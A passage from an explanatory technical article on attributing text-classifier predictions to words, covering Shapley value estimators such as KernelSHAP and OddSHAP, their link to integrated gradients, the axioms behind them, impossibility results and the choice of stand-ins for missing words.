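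An estimator can also draw separate orders for each token. This roughly doubles the number of runs, since a token can no longer share runs with its neighbors in the order, but the estimator can use more runs for tokens whose contributions vary a lot. The 2022 survey by Chen and colleagues compared such estimators on decision-tree models for tabular data. With 10 and 79 features, a version of KernelSHAP, the method described next, converged fastest. With 280 features, separate sampling for each feature did best, probably because many features hardly mattered and needed few runs. The same may be true of a long document full of unimportant words, but the survey didn't test text.

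### KernelSHAP

Lundberg and Lee (2017), in *A Unified Approach to Interpreting Model Predictions*, introduced SHAP (SHapley Additive exPlanations), now both a family of methods and a widely used software library. Their KernelSHAP method replaces the averaging with a regression. It approximates the classifier's output on any coalition by a constant plus a fixed score for each token present, and chooses the scores that minimize

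sum over S of w(S) × [v(S) − φ₀ − (sum of φᵢ for i in S)]²

with the weights

w(S) = (n − 1) / [C(n, |S|) × |S| × (n − |S|)]

Here C(n, |S|) is the number of coalitions of size |S|. The denominator is zero for the empty coalition and the full text, so their weights are infinite. In practice, the approximation must match the classifier exactly on both, which guarantees completeness. Lundberg and Lee show that a regression on all the coalitions with these weights gives exactly the Shapley values.

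For "not bad", matching the two extremes requires φ₀ = 0 and φ("not") + φ("bad") = 0.6. The two single-word coalitions have equal weight. Writing a for the score of "not", the regression minimizes

(−0.2 − a)² + (−0.8 − (0.6 − a))²

The minimum is at a = 0.6, which leaves 0 for "bad", as before. These Shapley values are the regression's best fit, but they still predict 0.6 for "not" alone and 0 for "bad" alone, while the classifier gives −0.2 and −0.8. Both predictions are too high by 0.8 because a sum of one score per word cannot express negation.

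The weights favor very small and very large coalitions. The total weight of all coalitions of size s is (n − 1)/(s(n − s)). With 10 tokens, sizes 1 and 9 carry about 39% of the total weight, although they include only 20 of the 1,022 coalitions that are neither empty nor full. The 252 coalitions of size 5 share about 7%. Intuitively, a token on its own, or a text missing only that token, shows clearly what the token does, while a half-empty text mixes the effects of many tokens.

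KernelSHAP saves runs by sampling coalitions instead of using them all. It draws them with probabilities proportional to w and runs the classifier on each one. It then solves the regression for all the tokens at once, so every run contributes to every token's score.

According to the SHAP documentation, the library's version makes 2n + 2,048 runs by default. Since version 0.47.0, its default has also been to keep only the ten most important features. On a 50-token review, at least 40 tokens would then get a score of exactly zero, and the other ten would together account for the whole output. Users who want a score for every word can turn this setting off.

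### How much the scores change from run to run

Sampling makes the scores depend on chance. Yang, Yin and colleagues (2023), in *Efficient Shapley Values Estimation by Amortization for Text Classification*, measured how much. They explained BERT classifiers on 500 texts from each of two datasets, Yelp reviews and MNLI, where the task is to decide whether one sentence follows from another. They repeated each estimate with five random seeds and compared the resulting rankings of the tokens. In this table, a correlation of 1 means identical rankings, and the times are for one text on an A100, a data-center graphics processor:

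| Estimator | Yelp: correlation between seeds | Yelp: shared words in top five | Yelp: seconds | MNLI: correlation between seeds | MNLI: seconds |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| KernelSHAP, 25 coalitions | 0.04 | 0.43 | 1.9 | 0.06 | 0.3 |
| KernelSHAP, 200 coalitions | 0.16 | 1.09 | 3.5 | 0.24 | 2.0 |
| KernelSHAP, 2,000 coalitions | 0.37 | 2.45 | 33 | 0.52 | 20 |
| KernelSHAP, 8,000 coalitions | 0.63 | 3.73 | 123 | 0.76 | 89 |
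| Sampling 25 orders | 0.84 | 3.41 | 184 | 0.75 | 128 |

Yang and colleagues describe 200 coalitions as a typical number in published work. With 200, two runs on the same Yelp review agreed on only about one of the five most important words, so a heat-map from such a run is mostly noise.

The correlation is a somewhat harsh measure because most words in a long review have scores near zero, so a tiny error can reorder them. The overlap in the top five words is closer to what a reader of a heat map cares about. KernelSHAP with 8,000 coalitions had slightly better overlap than sampling 25 orders on both datasets and took less time.

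Small numerical errors don't guarantee a stable ranking. With 25 coalitions on Yelp, the mean squared difference between scores from different random seeds rounded to 0.00, but the correlation between the rankings was only 0.04. With integrated gradients, the ranking tends to settle before the scores do. One likely reason is that integrated gradients evaluate the same points on every run, so no random noise reorders words with similar scores.

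Scores are less stable for longer texts, and Yang and colleagues found that stability had already dropped considerably at 20 tokens. They suggest this happens because particular phrases can have a large effect on the label, and a random coalition becomes unlikely to contain the right words together as the text grows.

### Getting more from each run

A popular improvement to KernelSHAP is to pair every sampled coalition with its complement, the coalition of all the other tokens. Fumagalli, Butler and colleagues (2026), in *An Odd Estimator for Shapley Values*, explain why this works. Any value function splits into an odd part and an even part:

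odd(S) = [v(S) − v(complement of S)] / 2

even(S) = [v(S) + v(complement of S)] / 2

The even part has the same value for a coalition and its complement, so whatever a token adds to one coalition, it takes away from another with the same weight. The even part's Shapley values are therefore all zero, and the Shapley values of v depend only on the odd part, which pairing measures directly.

For "not bad", the odd part is −0.3 with neither word, 0.3 with only "not", −0.3 with only "bad" and 0.3 with both. Adding "not" raises the odd part by 0.6 in either order, and adding "bad" never changes it, so all the variation between orders came from the even part.

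Fumagalli and colleagues use this in an estimator called OddSHAP. It fits decision trees to the sampled outputs to find groups of tokens that seem to matter, keeping only groups with an odd number of members, and then runs a regression on those groups. The regression allows for some interactions between tokens but ignores those that cannot affect the Shapley values.

They compared 11 estimators on eight tasks, one of which was explaining a DistilBERT sentiment classifier on 14-token texts, short enough to compute the exact values. All the estimators had a budget of 1,440 runs, about 9% of the possible coalitions. The typical errors below are square roots of the published mean squared errors:

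| Estimator | Typical error |
|---|---|
| Sampling orders | 0.025 |
| LeverageSHAP (an improved KernelSHAP) | 0.0088 |
| OddSHAP | 0.0068 |
| RegressionMSR (decision trees plus a correction) | 0.0056 |

OddSHAP had the best average rank over the eight tasks, but RegressionMSR beat it on text. The error from sampling orders falls with the square root of the number of runs, so sampling would need about eight times as many runs to match LeverageSHAP. For short texts, a good regression method is therefore a better choice than sampling orders.

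The estimators in this comparison choose their coalitions without using the classifier's outputs. *ShapleyOG*, by Rundel, Witter and colleagues (2026), uses the outputs so far to choose which coalitions to run next. It keeps a statistical model of the value function, including how uncertain each value is, and picks the pair of complementary coalitions that should most reduce the uncertainty about the Shapley values. Over 14 tasks it had the lowest error at every budget, sometimes with about half as many runs as OddSHAP.

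The advantage was smaller on text. On 14-token film reviews, ShapleyOG's average rank among seven estimators was 2.9 with 256 runs and improved to 1.7 with 8,192, which is half of all coalitions. Choosing the coalitions also takes time. Averaged over the tasks, ShapleyOG was the most accurate for a given total time if one run of the model took a tenth of a second or more, but OddSHAP was faster at a hundredth of a second. Small text classifiers mostly fall between the two, so spending time on choosing coalitions makes more sense for larger models. Neither paper tested long texts, and their tasks with 60 or more players used other kinds of data, so it is unclear how well these estimators would do on a 500-token document.

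### Looking only at nearby words

Another way to save runs is to assume that words interact mainly with their neighbors. The L-Shapley method of Chen, Song and colleagues computes each token's Shapley value within a window of k tokens on either side, treating everything outside the window as absent. With k = 1, the window for "not" is "is not heartwarming". The score for "not" is a weighted average of its marginal contributions on its own (weight 1/3), with "is" (1/6), with "heartwarming" (1/6) and with both (1/3). Neighboring windows overlap, so scoring the whole text takes about 4n runs for k = 1 and 16n for k = 2.

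C-Shapley also requires the words to be consecutive. It uses "not heartwarming" but not "It not heartwarming", so the classifier reads fragments that look more like real text. The number of runs grows with k² instead of exponentially, which makes wider windows practical.

Chen, Song and colleagues prove that the errors are small if distant words carry little information about the word being scored, given the nearby words. If a measure of that information is at most ε, the expected error is at most 4ε for L-Shapley and, under a further condition, 6ε for C-Shapley. But nobody knows ε for a real text, and language often breaks the assumption. In "I would not, after three hours in a cold cinema, call this good", nine words separate "not" from "good", so L-Shapley with a small window never runs the classifier on both words together. Running the classifier more times cannot fix this error, because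 the method leaves those coalitions out. Each token is also scored in its own window, so the scores need not add up to v(N) − v(∅).

Each method had four model runs per token in the deletion tests, which measured the fall in the log-odds of the predicted class. L-Shapley did best for a convolutional network on film reviews. L-Shapley and C-Shapley both beat KernelSHAP, LIME and the sampling of orders for a network that classified news. On questions from Yahoo! Answers, C-Shapley did best by a wide margin, while L-Shapley did poorly, possibly because the LSTM relied on phrases longer than a three-word window can hold. KernelSHAP is very noisy with so few runs, so these results show that the shortcuts are useful when runs are limited, but not that they would beat a well-estimated Shapley value.

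### Grouping words in a tree

The SHAP library normally explains text with Owen values, a variant of Shapley values for players who belong to groups. It arranges the tokens in a tree, joining neighboring tokens into small groups and those into larger ones. Owen values average only over the orders that keep each group together. In "film not bad", if "not bad" is a group, "film" can come before or after it but never between its two words, which leaves four of the six possible orders. Four tokens in a balanced tree have eight allowed orders out of 24.

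The calculation starts at the top of the tree, where it treats the two halves of the text as players and divides the output between them, as for "not" and "bad". It then divides each half's share between its own two halves, once with the other half of the text present and once with it absent, and averages the results. The process continues down to single tokens. Each level has twice as many groups as the one above and twice as many contexts to try them in, so the number of runs grows with the square of the text's length. By this count, a balanced tree over n tokens takes about 2n²/3 runs.

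If the budget runs out before the process reaches single tokens, the credit stays with the groups. According to SHAP's *Partition explainer* page, this happens often and works well for text, where it makes sense to credit a stretch of neighboring words. A heat map may therefore show one score for a phrase, but this isn't evidence that its words contributed equally.

According to the SHAP documentation, a group always receives the credit it would get as a single player. This is useful if the groups match the phrases the classifier responds to. If the tree puts "not" and "bad" in different groups, the credit is divided along the wrong boundaries. Owen values still satisfy completeness, but they generally differ from Shapley values unless the model is linear.

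### Training a model to predict the scores

Amortized estimation does most of the computation in advance. Yang and colleagues computed scores for thousands of texts by sampling 25 orders for each, then trained a second BERT model to predict the scores directly from the text. Explaining a new text takes one run of this model, which they report finishes in under 50 milliseconds, about 60 times faster than KernelSHAP with 200 coalitions on Yelp.

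They judged accuracy by the correlation with scores from 25 sampled orders, since exact values were out of reach:

| Method | Yelp | MNLI |
|---|---|---|
| KernelSHAP, 200 coalitions | 0.24 | 0.35 |
| KernelSHAP, 2,000 coalitions | 0.51 | 0.60 |
| KernelSHAP, 8,000 coalitions | 0.70 | 0.74 |
| Trained model | 0.61 | 0.42 |
| 25 orders with another seed | 0.84 | 0.75 |

The trained model was much better than the low-compute version of KernelSHAP on Yelp but only slightly better on MNLI. Sentiment is probably easier because the same emotional words matter in many reviews. In MNLI, a word's importance depends on how it relates to the other sentence.

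About 5,000 training texts were enough for good results on Yelp. Preparing them takes 184 seconds each, or about 255 hours in total on one A100. It takes roughly 27,500 explanations to save that much time compared with running KernelSHAP with 2,000 coalitions on each text. Each new classifier needs its own training data, although a model trained on Yelp also worked fairly well when the same classifier was applied to film reviews, with a correlation of 0.50.

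The trained model always gives the same scores for the same text, which makes the scores look more certain than they are. When Yang and colleagues retrained it on the same data with different random seeds, the scores from different versions correlated at about 0.76. The trained model also never runs the classifier on the text it is explaining, so its scores may miss an unusual reaction to a rare word, which is often what someone debugging a classifier wants to find. Combining its predictions with a few sampled orders helps. On Yelp, adding two orders raised the correlation from 0.61 to 0.64, compared with 0.52 for two orders alone.

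### Comparing the number of runs

The cost of each method grows differently with the length of the text:

| Method | 50 tokens | 500 tokens |
|---|---|---|
| Leave-one-out | 51 | 501 |
| Integrated gradients, 50 to 300 steps | 50–300 gradients | 50–300 gradients |
| L-Shapley, one neighbor on each side | 200 | 2,000 |
| Sampling 25 orders | 1,227 | 12,477 |
| Owen values, full balanced tree | about 1,700 | about 170,000 |
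| KernelSHAP, library default | 2,148 | 3,048 |
| Exact Shapley values | 1.1 × 10¹⁵ | 3.3 × 10¹⁵⁰ |

A gradient takes roughly three times as much computation as a forward pass alone, because it also needs a backward pass, which takes about twice as much as the forward pass. Even so, integrated gradients take much less computation than sampled Shapley values for a long document, though they require access to the model's internals.

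KernelSHAP's default setting seems to need little computation for 500 tokens only because the number of model runs barely grows with the length of the text. It makes 43 runs per token for the shorter text and six for the longer one, so the longer text's scores will be much noisier.

For long documents, it often makes more sense to use larger units as the players, such as sentences or, for a prompted language model, parts of the prompt. If the 500 tokens form 25 sentences, sampling 25 orders takes 602 runs instead of 12,477. Each coalition then consists of whole sentences, which are closer to the classifier's training text, but the scores can't show which word in a sentence mattered.

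## How are the three methods related, and what do their axioms guarantee?

Leave-one-out, Shapley values and integrated gradients can all start from the same two texts, the full text and an empty baseline, but they take different routes between them. These routes can be described by giving each token a setting from 0 to 1. At 0 the token has the baseline's embedding, at 1 it has its own, and at 0.5 it has the vector halfway between. The possible settings for a two-token text form a square, with the baseline at one corner, the full text at the opposite corner, and one token present at each of the other two. Three tokens form a cube, and n tokens form an n-dimensional cube with 2ⁿ corners.

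Leave-one-out uses only the n edges that lead into the full-text corner. Shapley values average over all n! routes that run along the edges from the baseline to the full text, turning one dial at a time all the way from 0 to 1. Integrated gradients turn all the dials together and so follow the diagonal. (The slope of the output with respect to a token's dial is the dot product of its embedding difference and the gradient, so this gives the same token scores as adding up the embedding dimensions.)

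Deleting tokens produces separate, shorter texts with no inputs between them. Shapley values and leave-one-out can still use deletion because they only compare the model's outputs on whole texts. Integrated gradients cannot, because they follow a continuous path from a baseline vector to the input.

*The Many Shapley Values for Model Explanation* (Sundararajan and Najmi, 2020) explains that the edge routes used by Shapley values and the diagonal used by integrated gradients are two ends of a scale. If we split each feature's change from baseline to input into m small steps and treat every step as a separate player, Shapley values average over staircase routes through the inside of the cube. As m grows, these routes concentrate around the diagonal, and for a smooth function the scores approach those of integrated gradients.

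### From sharing costs to sharing credit

Integrated gradients and Shapley values both come from the economics of cost sharing, where people who each demand some amount of a service must split the cost. The Shapley-Shubik method adds people in a random order, each with their whole demand at once, and charges each person the average increase in cost from adding them. The Aumann-Shapley method, published in 1974, raises everyone's demand from zero in proportion and charges each person for the cost their demand adds along the way. Sundararajan and Najmi show that Shapley values with a fixed baseline generalize the Shapley-Shubik method, and that integrated gradients generalizes the Aumann-Shapley method.

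In cost sharing, the baseline is clear because everyone can demand nothing, but text has no obvious baseline. The cost also never goes down when someone demands more, whereas adding "not" to a review can easily lower a classifier's score. This second difference later undermined a proof about integrated gradients.

### When the two methods agree

In 1972 the game theorist Guillermo Owen, after whom Owen values are named, found an exact link between the two routes. Start with the value function v, which is defined only at the corners of the cube, and fill in the inside with

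F(p) = sum over S of v(S) × (product of pᵢ for i in S) × (product of 1 − pⱼ for j not in S)

The multilinear extension of v, written F, is the average output when each token i appears independently with probability pᵢ. It is called multilinear because F changes linearly with each probability when the others stay fixed.

Integrated gradients on F, from all dials at 0 to all dials at 1, give exactly the Shapley values of v. The proof takes three steps:

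1. The slope of F with respect to pᵢ is the average of v(S with i) − v(S), where S is a random set of the other tokens.
2. On the diagonal every probability equals t, so a particular set S of s tokens comes up with probability tˢ(1 − t)ⁿ⁻ˢ⁻¹.
3. Integrating this probability from t = 0 to t = 1 gives s!(n − s − 1)!/n!, which is the weight of S in the Shapley formula.

If every token arrives at a random time between 0 and 1, all orders are equally likely. When token i arrives at time t, each other token is already there with probability t. Moving along the diagonal is therefore the same as going through token i's possible arrival times.

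For "not bad", write a for the dial of "not" and b for the dial of "bad". The four scores from the earlier example (0, −0.2, −0.8 and 0.6) give

F = −0.2a − 0.8b + 1.6ab

On the diagonal, the slope is −0.2 + 1.6t for "not" and −0.8 + 1.6t for "bad". The averages of these slopes, 0.6 and 0, are the Shapley values of the two words.

A real network is not multilinear between "off" and "on". With both dials at 0.5, F is −0.1, the average of its values at the four corners, but a real network's output for two half-strength embeddings could be almost anything, since it never trained on such vectors. *Axiomatic Attribution for Multilinear Functions* (2011) proves that the two methods agree across all inputs and baselines if and only if the function is a multilinear function plus a sum of single-input functions.

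### Where they part

The table compares the methods on two simple functions with a zero baseline and the input (5, 1), and on the "great film" classifier from earlier. Each cell gives the first input's score, then the second's.

| Function | Change to explain | Leave-one-out | Shapley values | Integrated gradients |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| (x₁ + x₂)³ | 216 | 215, 91 | 170, 46 | 180, 36 |
| min(x₁, x₂) | 1 | 1, 1 | 0.5, 0.5 | 0, 1 |
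| Probability for "great film" | 0.4820 | 0.2510, 0.0294 | 0.3518, 0.1302 | 0.3615, 0.1205 |

For the cube of the sum, the inputs add up to 6t along the diagonal, so the slope with respect to each input is 3(6t)² = 108t². The slope averages 36 as t goes from 0 to 1, and multiplying this by the input values 5 and 1 gives integrated gradients of 180 and 36. For the Shapley value, x₁ adds 5³ = 125 if it comes first and 6³ − 1³ = 215 if it comes second, an average of 170. Similarly, x₂ adds 1 if it comes first and 91 if it comes second, an average of 46.

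Splitting each input into two steps, as in the staircase argument, changes the Shapley values to 175 and 41. With ten steps, they are 179 and 37.

The two methods differ more on the minimum. Along the diagonal, x₂ is always the smaller input, so the output depends only on x₂ and integrated gradients give it all the credit. Shapley values give each input one half, because adding either input first leaves the minimum at 0 and adding the other raises it to 1. The 2020 revision of Sundararajan and Najmi's paper prints 2.5 and −1.5 instead, but these values do not follow from the paper's own definition. Sundararajan and colleagues worked a similar example in 2017, with the input (1, 3), and correctly gave Shapley values of one half each. They considered the choice between the two methods' answers somewhat subjective.

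A practical drawback of integrated gradients is that the scores can jump when the input changes slightly. If x₂ stays at 1 and x₁ falls from 1.01 to 0.99, all the credit moves from x₂ to x₁, while the Shapley values only change from 0.5 to 0.495 each. Lundstrom, Huang and Razaviyayn (2022) prove in *A Rigorous Study of Integrated Gradients Method* that there may be no limit on how fast the scores change with the input when a network contains ReLU or max functions. If the network's gradient changes at a limited rate, so do the scores.

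For "great film" the difference is small, and it disappears if we explain the logit, where all three methods give 3 and 1.

Lundstrom and Razaviyayn (2023), in *Four Axiomatic Characterizations of the Integrated Gradients Attribution Method*, argue for integrated gradients using a more extreme function, x₁¹⁰⁰ × x₂. At the input (2, 2), with a zero baseline, the function equals 2¹⁰¹. Shapley values split this equally between x₁ and x₂, while integrated gradients give 100/101 of it to x₁, which accounts for 100 of the 101 factors in the product. Lundstrom and Razaviyayn regard the equal split as naive.

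This argument seems weaker for text, where each word is either absent (0) or present (1). When a and b can only be 0 or 1, a¹⁰⁰ × b and a × b are always equal, so classifiers with these two formulas would give identical outputs for every combination of present and absent words. Integrated gradients would still assign the two words 100/101 and 1/101 in the first classifier and 1/2 each in the second. The entire difference would come from blended embeddings that no user can type. Shapley values would be the same for both classifiers, although they depend on sentence fragments that users rarely type.

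### The axioms

Sundararajan and colleagues started from axioms, properties that a method should have for every model and input, because it is hard to tell a bad explanation from a bad model by experiment. The table lists the main axioms. For Shapley values, it covers the version computed from a fixed baseline.

| Axiom | Requirement | Leave-one-out | Shapley values | Integrated gradients |
|---|---|---|---|---|
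| Completeness | The scores add up to the output at the input minus the output at the baseline | No | Yes | Yes |
| Dummy | An input that never affects the output scores zero | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Linearity | If a model is a weighted sum of two others, so are its scores | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Symmetry | Two interchangeable inputs with equal values, and equal baseline values, get equal scores | Yes | Yes | Yes |
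| Affine scale invariance | Changing an input's units or zero point, such as from Fahrenheit to Celsius, does not change the scores | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Demand monotonicity | If raising an input never lowers the output, it never lowers that input's score | Yes | Yes | No |
| Proportionality | If the output depends only on the sum of the inputs and the baseline is zero, scores are proportional to the inputs | No | No | Yes |

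Of the first four axioms, leave-one-out fails only completeness, so the axiomatic case against it depends on whether the scores need to add up. They do if a heat-map is supposed to show each word's share of the output, but not if the reader only wants to know how removing a word changes the output.

Integrated gradients violate demand monotonicity on the minimum of x₁ and x₂. With x₂ at 1, raising x₁ from 0.5 to 5 doubles the output from 0.5 to 1 but lowers the integrated gradients score of x₁ from 0.5 to 0. Its Shapley value rises from 0.25 to 0.5. Shapley values violate proportionality on the cube of the sum, where inputs in the ratio 5 to 1 have Shapley values of 170 and 46, a ratio of about 3.7 to 1.

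Sundararajan and colleagues add implementation invariance, which requires equal scores for any two networks that compute the same function. All three methods satisfy it because they use only the function's outputs or gradients. Some faster approximations do not, such as Lundberg and Lee's Deep SHAP, which applies Shapley values layer by layer. Sundararajan and Najmi point out that for a product of three inputs, all equal to 1, Deep SHAP gives 1/4, 1/4 and 1/2 if the network multiplies the first two inputs first, and 1/2, 1/4 and 1/4 if it multiplies the last two first. The exact Shapley values are 1/3 each.

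Lerma and Lucas (2021), in *Symmetry-Preserving Paths in Integrated Gradients*, show that completeness can fail even when a function is continuous and differentiable almost everywhere. For max(x₁, x₂), the straight path from (0, 0) to (1, 1) lies entirely on the kink where the two inputs are equal and the slopes do not exist. Their corrected completeness result requires a limit on how steep the function can be, and slopes that exist at almost every point on the path. This problem rarely matters in practice, because a path between word embeddings is unlikely to run along a kink for any distance.

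### Do the axioms pick out one method?

For a fixed value function v, Shapley values are the only scores that satisfy completeness, dummy, linearity and symmetry. This is because any v is a sum of pieces, each of which contributes a fixed amount when all the tokens in some group are present and nothing otherwise. For each piece, dummy gives zero to tokens outside the group, and symmetry and completeness divide the amount equally among the tokens inside it. Linearity then lets us add up each token's scores across the pieces. For "not bad", the pieces are −0.2 for "not", −0.8 for "bad" and 1.6 for the pair. Each word gets half of the 1.6, so "not" scores 0.6 and "bad" scores 0.

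All four axioms are needed. Lundberg and Lee claimed that symmetry follows from the other axioms in a related list, but Sundararajan and Najmi refuted this with a method that always adds the inputs in one fixed order. This method satisfies the other axioms in the list but violates symmetry, because it gives all the credit for a product of inputs to the last one added.

Integrated gradients satisfy the same four axioms without contradicting this result, because they also depend on the model's behavior between the corners. If methods can use that behavior, infinitely many satisfy the axioms, so proving uniqueness requires further assumptions.

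In 2017, Sundararajan and colleagues tried to show in two steps that integrated gradients is the only method that satisfies their axioms. They first stated that only path methods, which integrate gradients along a path from baseline to input, satisfy implementation invariance, dummy, linearity and completeness. They then argued that the straight line is the only path that preserves symmetry. Both steps turned out to be wrong as stated.

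The first step relied on a 2004 cost-sharing theorem by Eric Friedman. Lundstrom, Huang and Razaviyayn noticed that this theorem assumes costs that never fall and shares that are never negative. Their counterexample uses the function x₁ × x₂, the baseline (0, 0) and the input (1, 0). The path goes from (0, 0) to (0, 1), then to (1, 1), and finally to (1, 0). The second leg gives x₁ a score of 1, and the third gives x₂ a score of −1. These scores satisfy all four axioms, even though x₂ has the same value in the baseline and the input. If each variable could move in only one direction, x₂ would stay at 0 and get a score of 0. The scores therefore can't come from such a path or from an average of such paths, which is the kind of average Friedman's theorem describes.

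Lerma and Lucas found the gap in the second step. Symmetry restricts the path only when two inputs have equal values in both the baseline and the text. Otherwise the path can curve, and they give a formula for a curved path. They consider their curve artificial and still recommend the straight line for its simplicity. But two coordinates of a word embedding are almost never exactly equal, so the axiom hardly restricts the path for text.

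Adding an axiom called non-decreasing positivity repairs the first step. This axiom requires that no score be negative when moving inputs from their baseline values towards their actual values never lowers the output. Lundstrom, Huang and Razaviyayn prove that, for smooth models, the methods satisfying completeness, linearity, dummy and this axiom are exactly the averages over paths that never turn back. They extend the result to ReLU networks under some technical conditions. Shapley values and integrated gradients are both such averages, so these axioms allow both.

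Lundstrom and Razaviyayn then single out integrated gradients in several ways:

- Among methods that use one path that never turns back, only integrated gradients satisfy symmetry and affine scale invariance.
- Among all methods with a baseline, only integrated gradients satisfy linearity, completeness, affine scale invariance, non-decreasing positivity and proportionality.
- For smooth models, completeness, dummy, linearity and symmetric monotonicity are also enough. The last of these says that if one input's slope is never greater than another's, neither is its score per unit of change.
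- Integrated gradients are also the only method that divides products according to their powers, as in the x₁¹⁰⁰ example, and extends continuously from polynomials to other smooth functions.

Sundararajan and Najmi had already reported that Shapley values with a fixed baseline are the only method that satisfies completeness, linearity, dummy, affine scale invariance, symmetry and demand monotonicity. They also reported that if proportionality replaces demand monotonicity, the only such method is integrated gradients. Their proof turns each attribution problem into two cost-sharing problems. Lundstrom, Huang and Razaviyayn show that this step also fails without non-decreasing positivity, though it works when that condition is added.

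The choice between the two methods therefore depends on axioms such as demand monotonicity and proportionality, and neither of these is compelling for text. Lundstrom and Razaviyayn admit that proportionality looks more natural for investors sharing a return than for a model's inputs. They also doubt that a single best method exists, since no cost-sharing method has every desirable property.

### No axiom selects a baseline

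Every theorem above takes the baseline as given, and a method can satisfy completeness with any baseline.

The axioms leave the choice of baseline open, and that choice changes the scores for the "great film" classifier. Suppose we replace the zero baseline with a token such as [UNK], whose embedding contributes 1 to the logit, the same as "film". The baseline probability rises from 0.5 to 0.8808. Integrated gradients then gives "film" a score of 0 and "great" a score of 0.1012, which is the entire difference from the baseline probability. Shapley values and leave-one-out give the same scores, because replacing "film" no longer changes the probability.

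The three methods give the same scores under the new baseline, and each gives different scores than it did under the old one. Shapley values and integrated gradients each satisfy all their usual axioms under both baselines. In this example, switching from Shapley values to integrated gradients at a zero baseline changes each score by about 0.01, while switching the baseline changes the score of "great" by about 0.26.

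Sundararajan and Najmi see the freedom to choose a baseline as an advantage. A rejected loan applicant cannot become younger, so the explanation can use a baseline of the same age, which gives age a score of zero. This is sensible when the question suggests a comparison, which "Why is this review positive?" does not.

### What the scores don't tell us

*Problems with Shapley-value-based explanations as feature importance measures* (Kumar, Venkatasubramanian and colleagues, 2020) questions whether satisfying the axioms makes a score useful. The paper singles out linearity, quoting a game-theory textbook that calls it "not nearly so innocent as the other two", meaning dummy and symmetry. Without linearity, we could give an equal share to every word that has any effect. "Not" and "bad" would then get 0.3 each, and the inputs of a purely additive model would also get equal shares, however different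 their effects.

Linearity prevents this for additive models, but it can still happen with Shapley values when a model multiplies its inputs. Kumar and colleagues consider a product of independent inputs that each average zero. Every input gets the same Shapley value, even if one is far larger than the others. Integrated gradients with a zero baseline give the same result, because a product of different inputs is multilinear and the two methods agree on it.

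A second example shows that a positive Shapley value does not mean that increasing a feature would increase the output. Let f(x) = 2 − (x − 1)², where x has a mean of 0 and a variance of 1 in the population. A person with x = 1 has an output of 2, compared with an average of 0, so x gets a Shapley value of 2. But the output is at its maximum when x = 1, so any change to x would lower it.

Defenders can answer that the score is meant to explain why this output differs from the baseline's, not to give advice, and that choosing a desirable outcome as the baseline makes the comparison more useful. Kumar and colleagues reply that a person still can't learn from the score what one change would do, because the effect of that change is only one of the many marginal contributions being averaged.

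Bilodeau, Jaques and colleagues (2022), in *Impossibility Theorems for Feature Attribution*, turn this kind of example into a general theorem. It concerns questions about small changes, such as whether the output would rise if an input rose slightly. The theorem has three main conditions:

- The input can vary continuously around its current value.
- The baseline, or some of it if there are several, lies outside the range of changes in question.
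- The possible models include functions that behave in any given way within that range and bend freely outside it. Reasonably large ReLU networks qualify.

Under these conditions, no test based on the scores of a complete and linear method can beat random guessing in the worst case, meaning that its rate of detecting a behavior is no higher than its rate of false alarms. The proof is simplest for a model with one input, where completeness makes the score f(x) − f(x′). We can choose how the model behaves near x and still get any score by changing its value at x′. For example, the score can be 0.5 whether the model rises or falls near x.

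The theorem covers only complete and linear methods, and Bilodeau and colleagues prove that the plain gradient is enough to answer the question perfectly when the changes are small enough. Sarpong and Commey's summary of the theorem, as proof that no attribution method can satisfy a small set of reasonable requirements, is therefore too broad.

Bilodeau and colleagues give two results to address the objection that a worst case may never occur in trained networks. They show that, for curves of the form axⁿ − x with a drawn from a normal distribution, the sign of the score disagrees with the sign of the slope between 25% and 50% of the time, given a suitable baseline. They also trained ten networks on each of eight datasets, five of tables and three of images, none containing text. SHAP and integrated gradients were close to random guessing in almost all the tests. Gradients and LIME did much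 better on some of the tables, but no method did well on images.

Readers usually want to know what would happen without a word, rather than after a small change to its embedding. Removing the word means moving all the way to the baseline, so the theorem doesn't apply directly. But Shapley values can still fail to answer the reader's question. Suppose a second classifier ignores "bad" and scores 0.6 whenever "not" is present. Its Shapley values are the same as those of the "not bad" classifier, 0.6 for "not" and 0 for "bad". Yet removing "bad" lowers the first classifier's score by 0.8 and has no effect on the second. The Shapley values miss this difference because no pair of scores can hold all the information in a classifier's four outputs.

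*The Inadequacy of Shapley Values for Explainability* (2023) reaches a similar conclusion using logical rules. It defines a feature as relevant if it belongs to some minimal set of feature values that guarantees the prediction, and gives examples in which exact Shapley values are zero for a relevant feature and nonzero for an irrelevant one. *A Refutation of Shapley Values for Explainability* (2023) proves that irrelevant features can outrank relevant ones in functions of any number of yes/no inputs. These results show that Shapley values can mislead when read as a measure of relevance in this sense, but not that they are wrong as average contributions, which is how they are defined.

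*The Attribution Impossibility* (2026) gives a computer-checked proof that no ranking of features can be faithful, stable and complete when the features are strongly correlated. For example, if "great" and "superb" nearly always occur together, one classifier may rely more on "great" and an equally accurate one more on "superb". A ranking that stays the same for both classifiers must be wrong about one of them, unless it leaves the two words unranked. A ranking for one fixed classifier can still be right, but it may not hold for other classifiers, which limits claims about which words matter for sentiment in general.

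Bilodeau and colleagues recommend deciding exactly what we want to know and then running the model to find out. Their guaranteed test for continuous inputs needs roughly 20,000 runs to check ten features for sensitivity to small changes. Many questions about words need far fewer. For example, checking whether the label stays the same without "bad" takes one extra run, once we have decided what to replace the word with.

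## What can stand in for a missing word?

Leave-one-out and Shapley values both need a stand-in for an absent word such as "superb". It is tempting to look for the one that comes closest to "nothing", but different stand-ins make the score answer different questions:

| Stand-in for "superb" | Question the score answers |
|---|---|
| Deletion | How would the output change if the writer had left the word out? |
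| Zero vector or [PAD] | How would it change if the position held filler? |
| [UNK] | How would it change if the classifier couldn't recognize the word? |
| [MASK] | How would it change if a word stood here but was hidden? |
| Words from other texts | How does the word compare with whatever other texts have in its place? |
| Words from a masked language model | How does the word compare with others that fit this sentence? |

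Of the first four, only deletion produces a text someone could type. A person who wants to know whether dropping a word would get an email past a spam filter can test this directly by deleting it, even if the result is ungrammatical, because the filter would receive exactly that text.

Deletion is less suitable for measuring what a word's meaning contributed. Harbecke and Alt (2020), in *Considering Likelihood in NLP Classification Explanations with Occlusion and Language Modeling*, imagine a sentiment classifier that treats ungrammatical text as negative. It labels "It 's a masterpiece." positive, but removing almost any word makes the sentence ungrammatical and turns the label negative. Many words in a positive review then get high scores just because the sentence is ungrammatical without them. In a negative review, deleting such words leaves the label negative, so they score about zero.

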